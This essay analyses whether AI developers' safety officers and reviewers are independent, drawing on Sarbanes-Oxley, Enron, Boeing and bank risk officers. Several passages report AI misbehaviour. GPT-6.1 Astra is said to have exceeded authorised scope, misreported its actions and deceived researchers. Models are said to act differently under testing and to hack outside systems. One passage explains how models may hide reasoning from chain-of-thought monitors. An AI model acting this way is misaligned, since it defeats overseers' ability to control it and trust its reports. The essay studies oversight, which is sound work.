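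Version 3.4 then changed the definition so that a model does not cross the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is a coherent reason. But the chief executive and the officer propose such changes, and the threshold constrains their own decisions. The board has to approve the changes after consulting the Trust.

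The Trust is the only body in this process that is supposed to have no money at stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which is a strong power but slow to use. The Trust cannot veto an ordinary Risk Report, so it would have to rely on directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would.

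The founders also keep considerable control. A company they own will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, except the election of the Trust's directors. Other employees get a class of shares that can vote on a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If they were united, the people with a financial interest in Anthropic could therefore defeat the trustees, who have none.

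### Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, a power it gained in April 2026. The policy sets these conditions for reviewers:

- They need significant experience of testing AI for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, including how such tests can mislead.
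- Their incentives must favour candour. Teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies should not do the work.
- The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation may have neither a financial interest nor a close personal relationship with anyone at the company, such as a relative, partner or housemate.

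These rules cover the self-interest and familiarity threats fairly well. The word "entirely" is a weakness, because an organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would pass that test, though it might still fail the general requirement of candour. The policy does not specify who pays the reviewers.

Anthropic consults the board about which reviewer to choose and needs the Trust's approval. This makes it harder for the company to keep looking until it finds a lenient reviewer, or to replace a strict one, as Enron did when it had Andersen replace Carl Bass.

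The reviewers give advice, and their approval is not required. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, by which time the chief executive and the officer have normally approved it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. Andersen's Houston team misrepresented Bass's opinion, but Anthropic could not do the same to its reviewers for long, because they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

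In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, advocated similar steps across the industry. Such access should help evaluators find problems, but it does not give them a veto.

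Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes another kind of second opinion, Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude has no salary or shares to lose, but Anthropic trained it and the assessment concerns models from the same family, so it could share the fault it was supposed to find, which would be a common-cause failure. The policy warns that future AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence.

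### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews test results and safeguards and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

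When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it placed that committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the foundation's board but not the company's. The committee can halt a release, which Anthropic's Trust cannot do. But like the FAA with Boeing, it depends on the company for test results. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so a costly delay could reduce the money it has for charity, even if its directors gained nothing personally.

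Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework contain less detail about who decides. The table's entries for the three companies describe 2025 documents, which may have changed since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 2026.

| Company and version | Who assesses the model | Who approves it | Check from outside management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust learn afterwards, but must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
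| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Internal teams and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board committee oversees, and the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Internal teams | An internal governance body that the framework does not identify | None specified |
| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team | None specified |

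All four companies pay both the people who assess a model and the people who approve it. At OpenAI, the safety specialists can only make recommendations, much as Andersen's Professional Standards Group could only advise the Enron audit team. Anthropic's arrangement is formally stronger because its safety officer has a part in the final decision, but that officer is a founder, who has more reason than an ordinary employee to want the company to grow.

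### Pay in shares

AI developers pay staff partly in shares and have little reason to publish how much they give safety staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors.

A stock market listing makes such shares easier to sell and gives them a visible daily price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a listing could let some Anthropic employees sell equity they had earned. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, it was valued at $1.5 trillion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that the company sold about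 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer. Existing holders therefore sold only about 24 million, worth $2 billion, or little more than 0.1% of the company.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes billions of shares that insiders cannot yet sell. The stock began trading at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on November 20. An employee whose shares were worth $5 million at the opening price had lost about $1 million on paper within days. Someone in that position has a strong personal interest in what investors think of the next model.

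OpenAI is still preparing to go public. It filed confidentially in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), when investors valued it at $852 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December, OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A company trying to win over investors has an extra reason to release impressive models on time.

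Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June 2026. All three earn money from other businesses, so delaying one model should usually affect their share prices less than it would Anthropic's.

Shares can also make staff more careful, since a disaster could ruin the company. But an employee can lose no more than her shares, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose an officer owns $5 million of shares. A delay would certainly lower their price by 3%, while a release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that makes them worthless. The delay would cost her $150,000 and the release an average of $50,000. If she considered only her own money, she would approve the release, even if the accident would kill thousands of people.

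These numbers are invented, and few safety staff think only about money. Many chose the work because they were worried about AI, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens the financial motive but leaves others. A founder who believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead may find it hard to approve a delay that would put a competitor ahead. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his essay, writing that responsible practices spread more effectively from a leading company, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

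### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has held back at least one valuable release. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October.

*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Gangwar adds that the model was expected to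 be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so shelving it probably had a real commercial cost.

The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release at OpenAI even when the company is preparing to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about cases where safety and profit conflict more sharply. Customers don't want an agent that uses their apps without permission and misreports what it did, so the model might have been a bad product as well as unsafe. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Boeing's 2017 decision to halt MAX flights for a few days was similar, because the problem was clear and the delay turned out to be short.

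It would help to know who wanted the release and who opposed it. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the 2025 framework gave the final choice to the chief executive or his designee. If the chief executive agreed with her from the start, the episode is weak evidence of whether she could have stopped a model he was determined to release.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's pause. On November 30, less than two weeks after the company's listing, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Few executives who cared only about the share price would delay products so soon after a listing. But Amodei announced the pause himself, so it does not show whether his staff could have imposed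 one. Pausing general release also does not by itself stop a company from developing models or using them internally.

### Complaints about haste and pressure

Staff have complained more than once about hurried testing at OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One person involved said they had basically failed at the process. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

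In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, instead of the months they had previously had. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could well have saved a lot of time, so the shorter schedule does not prove that the tests got worse. But automation does not give testers more time to think about a surprising result, and some of them complained about the change.

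Anthropic faces a different complaint, mainly from outsiders. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting, says that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as claiming that its business will lose to rivals if it does not build such AI. Amodei answers that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is not a neutral judge of that record, but the pause in releases gives his claim some support.

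OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer tying employees' shares to their silence. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company removed the terms and released former employees from the promise.

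Anthropic's policy now prohibits agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who resigns in protest can still expect to lose her unvested shares, which may be worth more than her salary if her company's value is rising quickly.

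## Applying the Sarbanes–Oxley rules to safety staff at AI developers

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act governs financial reporting by public companies and does not require a developer to test an AI model or hold back an unsafe one. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet and xAI's owner SpaceX must follow it because their shares are listed. OpenAI is still private, so most of the act does not apply to it.

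Other securities laws can apply to what these companies tell investors about safety. A company that sells shares, even an unlisted one, must not mislead buyers about facts that matter to their decision. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle SEC charges over statements about the 737 MAX. According to the SEC, both knew after the first crash that MCAS was a continuing safety problem but assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. Boeing and Muilenburg neither admitted nor denied the findings.

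Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague promises, such as a claim to take safety seriously. Claims about specific events are riskier for a company. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, quotes a letter in Anthropic's prospectus in which the founders say the company withheld its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". If that were false, investors might have a case.

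But securities law requires only honesty, so a company can comply and still sell a dangerous product, as long as it describes the product accurately. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. An investor who had read that could hardly claim to have been deceived when the monitoring missed something. SpaceX's prospectus describes a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode in xAI's Grok chatbot.

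### Safety staff count as management

The act defines an audit as an examination of a company's accounts by an independent accounting firm, so an employee cannot perform one. SEC rules also bar anyone who works on an audit from owning even one share in the client. Any safety officer on a developer's payroll would be disqualified under these rules, however sound her judgement.

In the act's terms, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is most like a finance chief, who oversees the accounts and then certifies them. The staff who test models resemble the accounting department, or internal audit if they only check other people's work. Neither the officer nor the testing staff resemble the outside auditor.

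The Sarbanes–Oxley Act relies on penalties and outside checks, rather than independence, to keep managers honest. So a company that applies the independence rules for auditors to its own safety staff will get less from those staff than an investor gets from an independent auditor. Some of the rules are still worth adapting, because the threats they address also exist inside an AI developer.

### Banned services, rotation and cooling-off periods

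Section 201 bars auditors from selling a client systems they will later audit. An equivalent rule at an AI developer would bar anyone who built a model or its safeguards from signing off on the model. The same reasoning applies, since an engineer who designed a filter against bioweapons questions has as much trouble judging it impartially as an accountant has judging her own bookkeeping.

The small number of experts makes these rules hard to apply to safety staff at AI developers. The people who know best how to break a safeguard have often built one, and testers are most useful when they help engineers fix what they find. A developer could have two teams take turns building and reviewing models, so that nobody reviewed a model they had worked on. But each team would know that the other would soon be reviewing its work. Audit firms reviewed each other under a similar arrangement, which Congress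 ended in 2002.

The Sarbanes–Oxley rule on rotation is poorly suited to safety staff at AI developers. Section 203 requires the partner who leads an audit to leave it after five years. Anthropic's first safety policy dates from September 2023, so a five-year limit could not remove anyone who had approved models under that policy until September 2028. With a shorter limit, the company would lose expertise it can't easily replace.

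A worse problem is that a safety officer who rotates out of her post probably goes back to a research or product team at the same company, perhaps under a manager whose launch she delayed. If she expects this, she could become more lenient towards the end of her term. An audit partner who rotates off one client moves to another, where the first client has no power over her. Rotation would help at an AI developer only if the company guaranteed the safety officer a job elsewhere in the organisation, or enough money to leave.

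A cooling-off period like the one in section 206 addresses that fear more directly. An AI developer could bar its safety officers from joining a product team for a year after they leave the post. Officers who couldn't move straight into running a product would have one less reason to please the people in charge of it. However, ambitious researchers might refuse the post if it interrupted their careers.

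Applying the same rule to outside testers could backfire. Few organisations can test frontier models well, so disqualifying one for a year whenever one of its employees joined a developer might leave nobody to do the work. A developer could also get rid of a strict tester by hiring one of its employees. Public companies could in theory remove an auditor the same way, but they would have to hire a replacement firm that faces the same inspections.

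### Board committees

A developer could give a committee of independent directors the power to appoint its safety officer, set her pay and dismiss her, as section 301 does for outside auditors. This is the easiest of the rules to carry over, because it needs no new experts and doesn't slow down releases unless the officer objects. The reason for the rule is at least as strong for an employee as for an audit firm, since she depends on a single company while an audit firm has other clients.

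OpenAI and Anthropic already have bodies that could do this, but each company's structure affects how far such a body could go. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Gadinis, a Delaware court held in July 2026 that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". A committee at an ordinary Delaware corporation could still support a delay by arguing that an accident would cost stockholders more, but it would find it harder to defend a delay that protected only outsiders.

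According to the same filing, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of its founders' voting power. Nasdaq does not require controlled companies to have an independent committee set executives' pay. The law still requires an independent audit committee, but that committee's legal job is to oversee the accounts. No rule requires independent directors to set the pay of Anthropic's safety officer, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

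Independent directors also have to understand what they are told. A company must disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert, and the accounting profession has trained and examined such people for generations. Far fewer people could tell a board that a test of dangerous capabilities was badly designed, and many of them work for a developer or own shares in one.

### Certification without an agreed standard

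Section 302 already covers some safety statements at listed developers. The chief executive and finance chief must certify that, to their knowledge, the annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, including in what it says about risks. A fuller safety rule modelled on Section 302 would make the chief executive and the safety officer personally certify each risk assessment before a release.

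Like Sarbanes–Oxley, such a rule would deter deliberate lies but not self-deception. It would also be much vaguer than the original. When executives certify that accounts fairly present a company's condition, judges can use decades of accounting standards and court rulings to interpret that claim. There is no similar agreement on how likely a model must be to help a terrorist before it counts as unsafe. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a standard agreed today might soon be out of date.

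It would work better for the officers to certify facts about the testing and release than to certify that the model is safe. They could certify which tests staff ran, what the results were, what staff changed afterwards and who objected to the release, all of which a court could check. California already has a partial version of this rule. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

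Such a certificate would depend on good records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) makes this point about the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress to regulate advanced AI. He calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Houston team's inaccurate memos about Carl Bass support his argument. A developer could avoid such inaccuracies by having each objector write her own entry and letting nobody else edit it.

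### Pressure and retaliation

A rule modeled on section 303, which bars pressuring auditors, would forbid anyone at a developer to coerce or mislead the people who assess a model. The reason for section 303 also applies to AI developers, but within a company it is hard to separate coercion from ordinary management. A manager may legitimately tell a tester to hurry, drop a low-priority test or explain a surprising result. Congress faced the same difficulty when it protected Boeing's in-house certifiers, and it banned only blatant or egregious interference.

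Fast releases add to the difficulty, because a deadline can put pressure on staff without anyone threatening them. If a company announces a launch date before testing is finished, the testers know what result it wants. A developer could ban specific acts instead of trying to define improper pressure. It could refuse to set a launch date until the tests are finished, and stop managers responsible for the launch from choosing the assessors, rewriting their findings or reassigning them for a year afterwards. These rules would be easy to check, and the ban on reassignment would have protected Bass.

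Section 806 of the act protects employees who report suspected fraud. It would cover an Anthropic researcher who reported that the prospectus described a safeguard that did not exist. It probably would not cover one who reported that a model was dangerous if the company had already disclosed the danger. Fuller warnings to investors therefore reduce the law's protection for employees who want the company to act on those warnings.

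California fills some of this gap. Since January 2026, state law has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. The law covers only employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

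Protection also can't make executives act on what they hear. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff who can already raise concerns still need someone above them with both the power and a reason to respond.

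### What a delay costs an officer who owns shares

The hypothetical safety officer with $5 million of shares in her employer would lose $100,000 by refusing to sign if the resulting delay to the next model cut the company's value by 2%.

That is a lot of money to most people but a small change for a volatile stock. CBS News reported that on Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares fell from a high of $114.99 to about $95 by the afternoon. That fall would have cut a $5 million holding by about $870,000. An officer might hardly notice a further 2%, but she can't control daily swings, and she would know that the $100,000 depended on her signature.

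Her shares would also fall after an accident, but that gives her only a weak reason to refuse unless the fall is very large. If an accident has probability *p* and would cut the share price by a fraction *d*, refusing saves the officer money only when

*p* × *d* > 2%.

Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second MAX crash. If an AI accident had the same effect, the officer would lose money by refusing to sign off unless the chance of an accident was above 18%, which is far more risk than any sensible regulator would accept for an airliner.

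Changing how the company pays her changes the threshold.

| How the officer holds her $5 million | Chance of an accident above which refusing saves her money |
|---|---|
| Shares that fall 11% after an accident | 18% |
| Shares that fall 50% after an accident | 4% |
| Shares she forfeits completely after an accident | 2% |
| Deferred cash she forfeits after an accident | Any chance at all |
| Cash she keeps whatever happens | Her pay is the same either way |

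The table assumes that an accident can happen only if she signs and that the company correctly attributes it to her decision. It also leaves out her conscience, her career and any gain in the share price from a successful release.

**Fixed pay** removes the reward for approving, along with any financial reason to prevent an accident. European Union law similarly requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the results of the business areas they control. A developer could give its safety officer a diversified investment fund worth as much as the shares her colleagues receive, so the job would not mean a pay cut. Officers who already own shares would need to sell them, which can take time after a listing. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day. Selling that much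 would reduce the officer's loss only from $100,000 to $90,000.

Fixed pay would not make a safety officer neutral. In experiments by Moore and his colleagues, agents paid a flat fee still favoured the side they worked for. An officer who had spent years at a company would probably be more loyal than a volunteer who had spent an hour on the task.

**Deferred pay** gives her much more reason to be careful if she forfeits it when a model she approved causes serious harm. Making her wait for her shares does little by itself, because a delay and an accident would still move the price by the same amounts. In the version with cash, she would have a financial reason to refuse every model that carried any risk, so the company would need some way to overrule or reward her. With $5 million at stake, she would also have a reason to hide an accident, or to argue that a different model caused it. Some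 harms might not appear until long after the company had paid her.

**Removal only by the board** would reduce a cost that the table leaves out. Suppose the officer also has $3 million of shares that she would lose if she left the company, and that refusing would raise her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. Refusing would then cost her another $300,000 on average, three times her loss from the fall in the share price. If only independent directors could dismiss her, and only for misconduct, most of that cost would disappear without any change to her pay. The chief executive could still cut her staff or leave her out of meetings, so the directors would also need to control her budget.

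With these numbers, protecting her from dismissal matters more than changing the form of her pay. For a founder who is unlikely to be dismissed, the form of pay would matter more. The strongest arrangement would pay her in a diversified fund instead of shares and let only a board committee remove her. This would reduce the shared pressure on her but not eliminate it, because she would still work among people who want the launch.

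OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to accept that a listing can affect such decisions. He said in September that the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported. Investors later proved less interested in OpenAI than it had hoped, so safety may not have been the only reason to wait.

### Protected approvers at banks and drug makers

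Banks also employ people to object to profitable risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored about 70 large American bank groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid well relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less risk of extreme losses and better returns during it.

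Ellul and Yerramilli followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a stronger score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out, that part of the link arises because cautious banks are more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. The study also can't show that fixed pay works, since high pay of any kind, including shares, raised the score. High pay may instead help by making an officer harder for other executives to ignore.

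Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits in the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. This is the closest evidence there is for having a board committee oversee a safety officer, although few banks in those years had a risk officer who reported to the board.

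Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, did not have that protection when the bank dismissed him in 2004. He said he had warned that the bank was growing dangerously fast. HBOS asked KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate his complaints, and KPMG found no merit in them. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a government rescue.

Quality control staff at drug makers have a stronger legal position. Since 1978, American rules have required every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject each batch, and international guidance adds that the unit should be independent of production. The company pays the unit's staff, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects their records. If an AI developer adopted this model, the safety team could block a release itself, and if it allowed one, a regulator could later examine why.

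The legal power to reject a batch doesn't always protect the person who objects. In 2002 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, after the FDA had criticised the plant. She found serious problems and urged the company to stop shipments. The company made her redundant in 2003, and she sued on the government's behalf under a law against defrauding public programmes. In 2010 the company paid $750 million to settle criminal and civil cases, of which she received about $96 million. A safety officer at an AI developer would have a comparable prospect of a reward only if the company had also defrauded investors or the government.

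There is little evidence on how much safer quality units make drugs, because every manufacturer must have one, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. Quality units also have an easier task in one respect than safety teams at AI developers, which have to decide what the specification should be. A quality unit checks a batch against a written specification for strength and purity, and a second chemist can repeat the test.

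### Internal audit at AI developers

Some researchers want developers to add internal auditors who check the safety process itself. Neither Sarbanes–Oxley nor Nasdaq requires a company to have internal auditors, although the New York Stock Exchange does.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels an internal audit team could examine: the model, the surrounding systems and governance. The team could check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do. Its review of the surrounding systems could cover who has access to unreleased models and whether monitoring catches misuse. Its governance review could cover who may approve a release, who may override a safeguard and whether objections reach the board.

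The levels differ in how long an audit's findings stay useful. Findings about a model's safeguards go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around them. Auditing safeguards also takes scarce specialists and can delay a release. Decision-making rules change slowly, and ordinary auditors already know how to examine them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of individual models would miss two out of three releases. An annual audit of the approval process could still find that the chief executive had overruled the safety team on every release.

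Governance also receives the least outside scrutiny at AI developers. They already hire specialists to test particular models for dangerous abilities or security weaknesses, but the paper finds little evidence that anyone checks whether companies follow their safety frameworks as a whole. Anthropic's yearly procedural review is a partial exception.

A developer could employ its internal auditors directly, hire an outside firm to do the work, or combine the two. Gomez and her colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists as needed. Employees can see secret material such as a model's code with less risk of a leak, while outsiders look more independent. To limit leaks, the company could let the outsiders read sensitive files only in a secure room or for a limited time.

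The proposal would not give a developer an approver with separate interests, because an internal auditor depends on the same employer as the safety officer and may own the same shares. Gomez and her colleagues cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who foresaw difficulty in keeping auditors independent at fast-moving companies run by their founders. But an internal auditor does not have to approve the launch, so she is under less pressure, and her reports would make it harder for a chief executive to hide that he had ignored his safety staff. Enron's directors lost this check when the company handed much of its internal audit to Andersen.

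### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for advanced AI cover how companies divide responsibility internally. Companies can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

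Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a company to say who owns each serious risk, who supports and monitors the risk owners, who on the board oversees them, and who gives the board assurance that the process works. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the core business activities that could create the risk, such as research and product development. This is the closest AI regulation comes to the ban on auditing one's own work. Anthropic's 2024 choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't fit this rule well, though the company could have given the monitoring role to someone else.

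Under the Code, companies should also give staff incentives and enough independence to assess risks without bias. The Code does not define how much independence is enough, or whether someone with millions of dollars in shares can have that much. Gomez and colleagues note that companies may choose how to organise the assurance, so a company could assign it to its own employees.

### The White House Accord

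On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The document has two pages, one of which is signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits that closely resemble the system for company accounts. In December, the companies agreed on dates for these layers (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

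| Layer of the Accord | Closest equivalent for company accounts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Financial controls under section 404 | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The outside auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date to finish |
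| An independent committee of the board | The audit committee under section 301 | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways their developers did not intend. The committee in the fourth layer receives reports from everyone in the other three. The internal team must ensure that the controls are "operating as intended, and that any issues are remediated", according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A team that both checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems could end up reviewing its own repairs.

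The Accord differs from Sarbanes–Oxley mainly in enforcement. It created no new legal duties, and it has no fines and no equivalent of the board that inspects auditors. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", and the Accord mentions that laws might follow. A listed company that falsely told investors it had hired an independent auditor would already be breaking securities law, so the promises may gain some legal force as companies report on them.

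The Accord also uses the word "independent" without defining it. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, pointed out that it leaves open who is qualified to assess a developer and how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow set of tests and then issues a favourable report (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Section 201 would forbid the equivalent in an audit of accounts, but the Accord would apparently accept it. A second assessor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would also keep careful auditors from losing work to careless ones.

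Both articles come from people who sell such assessments, and strict qualifications would help established firms keep out competitors. Their argument still fits the evidence from Gujarat. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), who does not sell audits, also wants independent bodies to set standards and audit the companies, though he opposes a regulator under White House control.

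The Accord is also vague about the board committee. Unlike section 301, it does not explicitly bar committee members from taking consulting fees from the company, or give the committee the power to hire and pay the auditor whose reports it receives. A chief executive could therefore choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm without breaking any promise in the document.

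## Outside auditors of AI developers and who should pay them

An outside auditor can add to a safety officer's sign-off even if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the White House Accord allows. The developer's managers do not decide the auditor's promotion, and the auditor need not own the developer's shares and can publish criticism if the contract allows it. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient with the developer, as Andersen did with Enron.

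### What METR found at Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of a developer's own risk assessment come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether companies could lose control of advanced AI agents. In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR a draft report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called the review a pilot of a possible accountability process. The company's safety policy did not depend on the report, because Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 was not capable enough to need one.

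METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outsider's questions can lead a developer to correct its own safety claims. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, and people who monitor the reasoning will miss it. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first reply could have been an honest mistake.

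METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it interviewed only one before it published. It could not verify some of the figures Anthropic gave it. Most of its conclusions therefore relied on what the company told it.

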